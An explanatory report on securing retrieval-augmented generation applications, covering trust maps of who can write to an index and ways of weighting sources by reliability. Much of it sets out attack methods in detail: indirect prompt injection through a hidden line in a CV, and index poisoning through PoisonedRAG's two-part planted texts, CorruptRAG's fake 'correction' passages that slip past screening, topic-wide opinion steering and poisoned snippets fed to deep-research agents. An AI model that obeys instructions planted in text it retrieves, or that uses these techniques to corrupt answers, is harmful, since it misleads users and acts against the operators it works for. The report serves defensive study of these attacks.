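# Trusted sources and checks on retrieved text in applications that answer from an index

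## How an index feeds a language model, and who relies on whom

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learned its facts during training, so it lacks information such as last week's price list or one employer's leave policy. Many applications supply such information from an index, a searchable store of short texts that software cuts from documents. When a question comes in, the application searches the index, copies the best matches into the model's input next to the question, and returns the model's answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique's usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, with a system that joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

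An organisation can change what such an application answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model. This is also the security problem, because anyone else who can change the documents can change the answers too. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 135 studies, points out that an attacker need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

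### From document to answer

For example, an employer's staff might ask an assistant about leave, expenses and suppliers. The assistant answers from the staff handbook, the intranet and a folder of documents from suppliers.

Before users ask any questions, a parser extracts plain text from each PDF, web page or slide deck. It discards much of what a person uses to judge a document, such as the letterhead or a "draft" stamp. It can also pick up text that a reader would never see, such as white letters on a white background. A second program splits the text into passages, which many developers call chunks. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million separate 100-word blocks. Short passages fit into a model's input and tend to cover one subject, but splitting can separate a rule from the sentence that limits it.

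An embedding model, usually separate from the model that writes the answers, then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores the passage and its embedding with metadata such as the title, the date, the address of the original, and perhaps the groups allowed to read it.

Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this preparation the offline phase and the answering of questions the online phase. In the online phase, the application embeds the question, and the retriever, which selects passages, looks for those with the nearest embeddings and returns the k best, known as the top-k. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question with one candidate passage at a time and then reorders the shortlist.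 The application next assembles the prompt, the whole text that goes into the language model, from its own instructions, the chosen passages and the question. The language model writes the answer, and the application may attach links to the passages.

Applications pass several passages to the model because the right one often isn't ranked first. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) reports a test on 180 documents with 25,050 automatically generated questions. The search ranked the right source text first for 68.58% of the questions and within the top ten for 92.77%, and it missed the text altogether for the remaining 7.2%. Passing on more passages therefore recovers many answers that a single result would lose, but it also lets a bad passage reach the model even if it ranks only tenth.

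### What "nearest" means

The usual measure of closeness between a question and a passage is cosine similarity, which *Multiple Abstraction Level Retrieve Augment Generation* (2025) gives in its standard form:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and c is the embedding of the passage. Each is a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The dot product q · c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖c‖ are the lengths of the arrows. Dividing q · c by ‖q‖‖c‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

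This example uses invented two-dimensional embeddings to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the question "How much paid leave do new staff get?" has the embedding (4, 3), which has length 5, and the handbook's correct figure is 25 days.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product | Product of lengths | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New staff get 25 days of paid leave." | (3, 4) | 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
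| "New staff get 52 days of paid leave." | (12, 5) | 63 | 5 × 13 = 65 | 0.97 |
| "The canteen closes at three." | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.00 |

The search has worked as intended: it found two passages about leave and put the canteen last. The false one happens to rank first.

Some systems convert the scores into what look like probabilities. *Multiple Abstraction Level Retrieve Augment Generation* raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the selected passages. For the three passages above, that gives 42%, 42% and 16%. These are shares of similarity that add up to 100% whatever the passages contain, so even the canteen notice gets 16%.

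Two details of real search affect which passages reach the model. Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the dot product alone, so the length of an arrow counted as well as its direction. Against the question above, (8, 6) scores 50 and (4, 3) scores 25, although both have a cosine of 1. They also used an approximate method of finding neighbours, because comparing every question with all 21 million passages would be slow. Approximate search can miss a close match, so a passage missing from the top-k may still be in the index.

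### Seven parties

People and programs share the work, and each acts on something it received from another. Here, saying that a program trusts an input means only that it processes the input without checking it.

| Party | What it does | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Controls a source and decides who may read it | That the other parties will keep to those decisions once a copy leaves the source |
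| Writer | Puts text into the source, with or without the data owner's knowledge | That the data owner will keep the text as written and show it to the right people |
| Indexer | Collects, parses, splits, embeds and stores documents | That the writers are honest and competent, and that the source's access list is correct |
| Index host | Runs the store | That each record from the indexer joins the right text, embedding and metadata |
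| Retriever | Selects passages, with or without a reranker | That the host returns what the indexer stored |
| Model | Writes the answer | That the passages are relevant, sound and open to this reader |
| Reader | Uses the answer | That the answer follows from the passages, and that the passages deserve belief |

Of all the parties, the writers are the easiest for an organisation to overlook. In the employer's case, they include the personnel department, every supplier who has sent a brochure, and anyone who can comment on an intranet page.

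*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places two trust boundaries along this chain. Outside documents cross the first when the system acquires them, and they can then stay in storage for a long time. Retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. The paper treats parsing and indexing as internal stages that an attacker can reach only through the documents. This is true of outsiders, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists insiders and operators with privileged access to data stores and settings. The internal stages are the easiest ones for them to reach.

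Data owners also rely on the services that handle their documents. Palanisamy and colleagues note that when one provider hosts everything, it may see the readers' questions, the retrieved passages and the embeddings. A data owner who gives documents to such a provider has to trust it to be discreet as well as competent. *TrustRAG* (2026), a design that keeps records about documents on blockchains, assumes that the service which retrieves passages and writes answers may misbehave. It binds the service to cryptographic commitments and a fixed ranking rule, so that others can replay the ranking and compare the results.

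*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a compromise at any single link can break the security of the whole system. A false passage does harm if the retriever selects it, the model repeats it and the reader believes it, so a check at any of these steps could limit the damage.

### Four questions to ask of a passage

Four properties decide whether an application should use a passage, and each needs its own evidence. Reliability is how likely the passage is to be right. Integrity is whether the text is unchanged since it was admitted to the index. Permission is whether the reader may see it. Authority is whether the text may give the model instructions. The similarity score is not evidence for any of these, and good evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, a file that nobody has altered may have been false from the start.

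Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, measured the gap in reliability that the 52-day passage showed. They tested 12 retrieval and reranking models on a benchmark that offers four ways to continue a statement. One is true, and the other three each contain a small error, such as "Wireless Bill" where the true sentence has "Telegraph Bill". The retrievers typically chose the true sentence 25–35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The language models they were built from reached 60–70%, though Wu and colleagues had to score those by a different method. The best retriever's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6% when it had to choose among 1,000 candidates instead of four.

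Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 reword the true sentences to resemble the question as little as possible. After this change, a retriever and a reranker correctly answered only about 30% of the questions they had got right before. This test is harsher than everyday use, because few indexes hold three near-copies of a true sentence with one detail changed. But similar conditions arise when an index keeps old versions of a policy beside the new one, or when somebody deliberately adds a false copy.

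Someone with access to the store can compromise a passage's integrity without changing its search score. If they change the account number in a passage about paying a supplier but leave the embedding alone, the score stays the same because the search compares embeddings. Huang (2023), in *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications*, lists this kind of unauthorised alteration among the inherent risks of databases that hold embeddings.

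Huang illustrates the permission problem with a company where marketing and research staff have different access rights. If a marketing employee asks when the next product will launch, the closest match may well be the research department's confidential plan, in which case better matching makes the leak worse. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that such a leak can happen even when the model itself is safe, since the fault lies in what the retriever fetched.

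Authority is the least familiar of the four. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Even if the CV is accurate, unaltered, open to the recruiter and a close match for the job description, it is only evidence about the candidate, and the system should not take instructions from it.

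### Instructions and passages in one stream

A person reading that hidden line would see that it comes from the candidate, but a language model has no comparable way to tell where its input comes from. Software breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. Lewis and colleagues joined the retrieved text to the question. Later systems mark the parts with special tokens or a sentence of explanation, but these marks are also tokens in the same sequence. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to the models' design, describes current models as having no built-in mechanism to tell instructions from data. A standard model starts from the same internal representation of a word whether the word appears in the developer's instructions or in a stranger's document.

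*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) gives a way to measure the problem. Take a task prompt s, a data prompt d and a probe x, a short text that reads like a task. Put the probe once at the end of the task prompt and once at the start of the data prompt, and compare the model's outputs:

separation = average of D( g(s + x, d), g(s, x + d) )

Here g is the model's distribution over outputs, D measures how much two distributions differ, and the plus sign joins strings. A model that separates the two roles well would act on the probe in the first case and treat it as material in the second, which gives a high score. If the application just joins the pieces, both cases produce the same string, s + x + d. The score is then zero for every model, however well trained, because joining the pieces removes the information about who wrote what before the model runs.

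With markers in place, models form some internal distinction between instructions and user text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared the internal states that 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts produced in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The statistical distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then declined through the later layers. The comparison covers one small model in compressed form, and the two sets of text differ in style as well as in role, so part of the distance may come from wording.

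NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C agrees that the two are similar but warns against relying on the comparison. Databases have a proper fix, the parameterised query, which ensures that the engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and he thinks it very possible that they never will.

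In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that a model will process while it works for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. The attacker doesn't need access to the application, only what NIST calls resource control, the power to modify a document or web page that the model will later read. Everyone who can write to an application's index has this power.

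The harm depends on what the application is allowed to do, which is why David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own or its user's rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose that the employer's assistant can search every supplier's file and send email. A document from one supplier might then steer it into sending out a competitor's prices, which the assistant has the right to see but the supplier does not. Ordinary software can also be a confused deputy, as when a retriever uses an account that can read everything to run a search for a reader with fewer rights. Engineers can repair the classical kind, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage that a misled model can do.

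How well a control holds depends on the attacker its designers had in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) connect the standard of assuming such an attacker to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers, and to the rule in security research that the adversary knows the system's design and has ample computing power. Many published defences have been tested only against a fixed list of old attack texts. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 of them with adaptive methods, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found no model that fully resists such attacks.

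## Listing who can write to the index and what a planted passage can do

An outsider can add text to the index just by posting a review or opening a support ticket. To find out who could change its application's answers, an organisation should therefore start with a trust map, a set of tables that lists every source, everyone who can change its text, and what each party accepts from the one before.

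Researchers have studied attacks on the collection far more than ways to protect it. Of the 64 attack papers in the review by Xu and colleagues, 42 start by putting malicious content into the collection. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect the collection, for example by checking where its documents came from.

### Drawing the map

1. **List every source.** Split a source wherever write access differs. An intranet counts as two sources if all staff can comment on some pages and only the legal department can edit others. Include attachments, comments and file titles, because the indexer may copy them too. Live web pages are a source if the application looks them up, and so are any notes that it saves from past conversations.
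2. **Name everyone who can write to each source.** Start with the access list, then add the people who get text in without an account, such as a customer who sends an email or a supplier whose PDF somebody uploads. Record whether the source checks who they are, whether a person reads new text before the indexer collects it, and how soon new text reaches the index.
3. **Follow a document from its writer to the reader.** At each handover, write down the claim that goes with the text, the evidence for that claim, and what the receiver takes as given.
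4. **Mark the gaps.** Wherever the receiver takes more as given than the evidence supports, the organisation needs better evidence or a more cautious use of the text.
5. **Redraw the map** when anyone adds a source or opens an old one to new writers.

The list needs separate entries for control of the indexing software and control of the content. A company that writes and runs its own indexer controls which sources it reads, how it splits them and what metadata it keeps, but the sources may still contain text from strangers. Another company may write all its own documents but pay a provider to index them, and the provider's staff could alter any passage. Someone who can post to one forum can add false passages about that forum's subjects, whereas someone who controls the indexer can change text from every source, including carefully edited ones.

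A successful login can hide the difference between knowing where text came from and knowing that it is correct. When the indexer signs in to a ticket system with its password, the login is good evidence that the text came from that system, but no evidence that a customer's account of a fault is correct.

### A support assistant with a million passages

Suppose a dishwasher manufacturer runs a support assistant that passes the five best-matching passages to a language model. All figures in this example are invented.

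| Source | Passages | Share of index | Who can write | Average passages per writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 40,000 | 4% | 12 staff writers | 3,333 |
| Support tickets | 260,000 | 26% | 50,000 customers | 5.2 |
| Public reviews and forums | 700,000 | 70% | Anyone | Unknown |

People outside the company wrote the text behind 96% of the passages. Customers have contributed an average of 5.2 passages each, slightly more than the five needed to fill a top-5 result.

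Five planted passages would make up only 0.0005% of this index, but the retriever ranks passages by similarity to the question, so a planted passage competes only with the closest ones. Suppose that eight honest passages deal with error code 47, the best with a similarity of 0.82 and the fifth-best with 0.74. A planted passage that scores 0.80 takes second place, and five that score above 0.82 take all five places. The other 999,992 honest passages don't affect the result. If the manufacturer added nine million reviews of other products, the planted share would fall to 0.00005%, and the same five passages would still reach the model.

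The second part of the map traces one piece of text, in this case a customer's statement in a ticket that holding the start button for ten seconds clears error 47.

| Handover | Claim that goes with the text | Evidence | What the receiver takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to ticket system | Holding the button cleared the error | The customer's login and order number | The customer owns the machine and has described it correctly |
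| Ticket system to indexer | This ticket is closed | The indexer's password for the ticket system | A closed ticket contains a fix that works |
| Indexer to index host | The text, embedding and metadata belong together | The indexer's password for the store | The record still shows that a customer wrote the text |
| Retriever to model | These five passages match the question best | Similarity scores | The passages are sound, and five people wrote them |
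| Model to reader | Holding the button clears error 47 | A link to the ticket | The manufacturer recommends this |

Every item in the evidence column may be genuine even if the customer is wrong. This evidence is weakest at the second handover, because support staff also close tickets when a customer stops replying. The manufacturer could strengthen it by having staff mark the tickets whose fix they have confirmed. The last row matters most to the reader, who sees advice under the manufacturer's name and may never open the link.

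### The two conditions

A planted passage changes an answer only if it reaches the model and then steers what the model writes. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a target question Q, a planted passage P and the attacker's chosen answer R, they are:

P is in top-k(Q), and model(Q, P) = R

In the second condition, P is the only passage the model receives. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside genuine passages. As *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* points out, the text must also override what the model learned about the subject in training.

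A text that meets one condition can fail the other. A copy of the question is an excellent match for it but contains no answer, while a persuasive false statement may use words that the search does not connect with the question. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition.

Planted texts worked best when they combined the question, which helps the search find them, with a false statement supporting the attacker's answer. In tests on Natural Questions, a benchmark with passages from Wikipedia, texts with both parts produced the attacker's answer in 97% of cases. Texts with only the false statement took about half of the top five search results and succeeded in 69% of cases. Texts that only repeated the question filled the top five every time but succeeded in just 3% of cases.

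### What PoisonedRAG established

The attacker in Zou and colleagues' study could choose a question and a false answer and add five texts to the index, but could not read the index or put questions to the model. In the harder version, the attacker also did not know which retriever the application used.

The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three benchmarks and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. The application used the language model PaLM 2 and passed on the top five passages. These are the results for the attacker who did not know the retriever:

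| Benchmark | Honest passages in the index | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

A large index gave no protection either, as five planted texts per question succeeded in 94–100% of cases against an index of about 21 million Wikipedia passages. Keeping the retriever secret did not help much, since attackers who knew which one was used did about as well, succeeding in 97%, 94% and 90% of cases on the three benchmarks.

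Zou and colleagues also attacked two more elaborate designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved passages before using them. On Natural Questions the attack still succeeded in 77% and 78% of cases. These designs mainly look for irrelevant passages, but a planted passage is highly relevant to its question. Against an agent, a program in which the model plans and runs several searches, the success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three benchmarks.

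These success rates depend heavily on how many texts are planted and how many passages the application passes to the model. With five of each, the model usually received only planted texts. When the application passed on more than five passages, legitimate ones were included and the success rate fell. An operator might conclude that retrieving more passages is enough, because the legitimate ones would outweigh the planted ones.

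### One passage instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether an attacker needs to plant most of the retrieved passages. For most of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them. The researchers then limited each attack to one planted text per question.

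Under this limit, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded for 69% of questions on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The paper's own method, CorruptRAG, succeeded for 97%. It plants a single text, worded as a correction, in which the true answer is out of date and the false one is current. This exploits the tendency of language models to favour recent information. One passage can therefore discredit the accurate passages beside it without outnumbering them, and the success rate stayed about the same when the application passed 30 passages to the model instead of five.

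A defence that adds more correct text to the model's input cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but that of a CorruptRAG text only from 97% to 80%. A language model that screened for attacks caught 95% of planted texts that contained explicit instructions, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, which make false claims without giving the model any instructions. Defending against CorruptRAG is therefore a matter of judging whether a text is reliable, rather than whether it has the authority to instruct the model.

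*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that several attacks phrase the planted text as a correction or update, as a legitimate revision would be. This is awkward for any organisation whose documents change. The manufacturer's index should contain passages stating that an earlier procedure no longer applies, and the assistant should prefer them. But if the assistant prefers any passage that reads like an update, a forum post can override the manual.

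Planted passages can also mislead other kinds of application. *ADMIT* (2025) attacks fact-checking systems, which have reliable evidence to draw on and must justify their verdicts. It reports an average success rate of 86% when 0.93 in every million passages are planted, which would be about one passage in the manufacturer's index.

### Whole topics and matters of opinion

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG target questions that have one right answer. Many questions to a support assistant have no single right answer, such as whether a dishwasher is reliable or worth repairing. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on opinions across a whole topic in *Topic-FlipRAG*. They collected arguments for and against more than 80 controversial subjects, had GPT-4o write 40 questions on each as a curious user might, and then removed near-duplicates.

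Gong and colleagues study an attacker who edits existing documents that already support the side the attacker favors. Light edits make a document match a wider range of questions on the topic, and adding a short string raises its rank further. For each topic and side, they chose the five lowest-ranked documents to edit. With one common retriever, whose details the attacker did not know, the edits raised the favored side's share of the top three passages by 22 to 26 percentage points.

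The answers then moved too, though less than the paper's headline figure suggests. A classifier scored each answer 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting. Under attack, the scores moved by an average of 0.49 with Qwen 2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1, both small models. But answers also varied without any attack, because models phrase things differently from run to run. Gong and colleagues subtracted that variation, which left shifts of 0.26 and 0.24, roughly an eighth of the scale. An adapted PoisonedRAG reached 0.09 and 0.10. Gong and colleagues also report that users' positions shifted by more than 16% after they used a poisoned system.

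Fact-checking would do little against this attack, since a document can argue one side without saying anything false. The bias comes from which documents the model sees. If a dishwasher seller reworded twenty critical reviews of a competitor's model so that they matched nearly every question about it, the assistant could give a one-sided answer made up entirely of sincere complaints.

### Agents that read public pages

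In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov dropped two more of the usual assumptions. Their attacker knows neither the user's question nor the searches that follow from it. Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They search the live web instead of a fixed index, so nobody has listed their sources in advance.

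The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription, to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the systems retrieved belonged to platforms where users write the content, most often Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. One YouTube video came up for 11 questions about comparing products. Anyone who can comment on such a page can therefore reach many users without guessing their questions.

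Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov avoided polluting the real web by adding their text inside the systems' own retrieval step, and only when a system had found the page by itself. They appended about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the search snippet of a single page. In one run, a remark about a nonexistent restaurant led Co-STORM to list it as "highly recommended" alongside real restaurants in Austin.

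| System | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invented item, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

According to the paper's results table, the middle range, 38–51%, is the share of reports that mention the invented item in runs where the altered page came up. The abstract describes it as the share that cite the planted text. The last column better shows how often a user would see the false recommendation. Longer passages planted at the end of full Reddit threads, where they made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, led to mentions in 18–31% of all runs.

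The systems' designs account for part of the difference. Co-STORM adds every retrieved snippet to its working notes. OmniThink selects only the pieces most similar to each section of its report, and this often left out the planted words. The topic also mattered. For the two topics on dietary supplements, the systems almost never retrieved the altered page, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly.

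After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a supplements forum recognised that they were already facing such attacks and changed their practices. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM. In 10% of the runs, Co-STORM's report named a compound that does not exist.

They could not test commercial products in the same way, but they counted citations to user-written pages. About 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to such pages, against 3 out of 748 for OpenAI Deep Research. These figures measure how exposed each product's reports are to user-written pages, not whether an attack would succeed.

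### Which assumptions hold in practice

These results all depend on what the researchers assumed about the attacker, and a trust map helps test those assumptions one source at a time.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov point out that research on poisoned indexes usually assumes the attacker can write to the index, which is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. For the manufacturer, the assumption holds for reviews, forums and tickets, but it holds for manuals only if one of the 12 writers is dishonest or an attacker takes over an account. Even on public sites, moderators may delete a planted text before anyone indexes it, and the deep-research study did not measure how long such posts survive. Moderation can also fail, and the study cites an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of false articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

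Attackers can often guess what customers will ask, since every owner of the same dishwasher sees the same error codes. They cannot guess the exact wording, and studies disagree on how much this matters. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that slight rephrasing could halve the effect of earlier attacks. They also trained a model to write planted texts that work for many wordings, so operators should not count on differences in wording to keep weakening attacks.

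An attacker using CorruptRAG must know the correct answer to contradict it. The attacker can get that answer from a public support assistant by asking, but an outsider may have no way to learn it if the assistant is internal.

The early experiments placed each planted text in the index whole. Real indexers split documents, and a split can separate the part that matches the question from the part that states the false answer. Hu and colleagues found that splitting severely weakened earlier attacks. Their own method, which allows for not knowing how a document will be split, was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at planting false facts. Short documents may never be split, and in the manufacturer's index these are the tickets and reviews, which are also the easiest to write to.

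Several of these studies tested small or old models. Topic-FlipRAG used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The deep-research study used GPT-4o-mini in the three systems it attacked, and PoisonedRAG's largest models date from 2023. Results for the strongest models of 2026 could differ, but many applications run on small models because they are cheap. In these experiments, greater capability gave little protection. PoisonedRAG succeeded in 97% of cases with both GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, while CorruptRAG's success rate fell only from 97% with GPT-4o-mini to 89% with the larger GPT-4o. A stronger model may notice that a passage contradicts well-known facts, but it has much less knowledge to check against when the false claim concerns a reset procedure that appears only in the manufacturer's own documents.

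Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, so a reply that named the false answer only to reject it would also count. They checked their results by hand and found similar rates. The largest gap was for the small model Vicuna-7B when the attacker knew the retriever, with 96% by the automatic count and 88% by hand. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separated replies that mention the false answer from replies that endorse it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

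The assumption that the attacker knows the questions in advance has weakened most since 2024. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of the 64 attack papers they cover as aiming at many or unknown questions, or at records the attacker has not chosen in advance. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address that broader aim. Testing a control against a fixed list of questions therefore covers only the narrower threat.

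### Honest errors and old documents

A wrong passage that nobody planted does the same harm as a planted one whenever it meets the two conditions. Honest mistakes often meet them because people write them in the ordinary language of the subject. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, told people to add glue to pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke, written before AI Overviews existed.

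PoisonedRAG includes a rough test of this case. One version of its attack leaves out the text added to make passages rank highly in the search, which makes its false statements more like honest errors than those in the full attack. With five of these statements per question, the attack still succeeded for 57% of the questions on MS-MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA. The match is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote the statements to be convincing, and five people seldom make the same mistake independently.

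Five people can easily copy the same mistake, though. Suppose a customer suggests on a forum that error 47 means a faulty pump, and others repeat it in their tickets before the engineers trace the fault to a sensor. The index now holds several passages, in different words and from different customers, that appear to confirm each other but all come from one guess. A trust map that records only who wrote each ticket would miss this, so it helps to also record where writers usually get their information.

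Outdated documents are harder to spot because they were once correct. If a software update changes the reset procedure, the old manual still matches the question as well as the new one does, and its 12 writers are as trustworthy as before. The date of a passage helps if the indexer kept it. A date that the writer supplies doesn't help against a CorruptRAG-style text, because its writer would claim a more recent date.

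The two causes need different responses once someone notices the error. An honest writer will usually correct or withdraw a text when asked, while an attacker may post another version. For each source, the map should list a person who can correct the text and how soon the index will pick up the correction. The manufacturer can name someone for the manuals and tickets, but it may have no one to ask about public forums and can then only remove its own copy.

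## Deciding how far to rely on each source

The trust map lists who can write to each source. The organisation must then decide whether to admit each source and how much its text should count when passages disagree. The organisation can keep a list of admitted sources, sort sources into tiers by hand, or have software estimate a score for each source from its record.

### Lists and tiers

With a list, the indexer collects text only from sources that someone has approved. A post on an unapproved forum never enters the index, however well an outsider words it. The rule is also easy to explain when an answer goes wrong. Someone has to decide on each new source and regularly review the old ones, since a site can change owners or open its pages to comments. The larger drawback is lost coverage. If the dishwasher manufacturer admitted only its manuals, it would keep 4% of its passages and lose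 every fix that customers found before the engineers did.

Tiers keep the weaker sources but give them less weight. For health information, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives peer-reviewed work a weight of 0.95, government documents 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-written text 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The paper describes these values as assumptions that were not learned from data, and does not claim they are the best. The eight weights are easy to maintain, and most of the work is labelling every document with its type. Because the weight depends only on type, a careful blog gets the same weight as a careless one.

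People who set tiers often go by reputation, which can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues compared their estimates of websites' accuracy with PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's standing. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, yet their accuracy scores were in the bottom half.

### How agreement becomes a score

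Dong and colleagues, who worked at Google, define a source's accuracy as the probability that the value it gives for a fact is correct. A site therefore loses nothing by covering few subjects. Nobody can check billions of facts by hand, so the method estimates facts and sources together. It treats a source as accurate if its facts are probably correct, and a fact as probably correct if accurate sources give it. The software works through a loop:

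1. Extract facts from each page in a fixed form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Give every source the same starting accuracy, 0.8.
3. For each fact, add up the weights of the sources behind each value and turn the totals into probabilities.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures settle.

The weight in step 3 is:

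weight = ln( n × A / (1 − A) )

Here A is the source's accuracy, n is the number of possible wrong values, and ln is the natural logarithm. In an example from the paper, six pages each have an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong values, so each page weighs ln 15, or 2.7. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give Kenya, so the totals are 10.8 and 5.4. Raising e to each total and dividing by the sum of the results for all eleven possible values gives a probability of 99.5% for USA and 0.4% for Kenya.

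Software can also misread a correct page, which would lower the page's estimated accuracy because of an error it doesn't contain. The team had earlier found that these extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves, so the full method estimates the reliability of its 16 extraction programs separately from that of the sources. The same problem arises in an index when a parser jumbles the columns of a table.

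Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages. They scored only pages with at least five correctly extracted facts, which left about 119 million. They then examined 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method finds accurate sites that a ranking by links would miss.

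### Scoring the sources of a language model

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loop for applications that answer from an index. Its system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately. For each test question, the language model writes one answer per source from that source's best passages, or replies that it doesn't know. A checking model discards answers that the passages don't support, and another model groups answers with the same meaning.

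All sources start with a weight of 1, and the answer to each question with the largest total weight becomes the provisional truth. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the provisional truth, leaving out questions it couldn't answer. Its new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and the vote repeats until the weights settle.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with nine simulated sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. These are the shares of correct answers on Natural Questions with the small model Llama 3 8B:

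| Bad sources out of 9 | Ordinary retrieval | Vote with equal weights | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The estimated weights did about as well as the true ones, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. But this result depends on how Hwang and colleagues built the bad sources. Each one picked its false answer at random from nine candidates, so two bad sources seldom agreed. Someone who controlled seven sources would put the same false answer in all of them.

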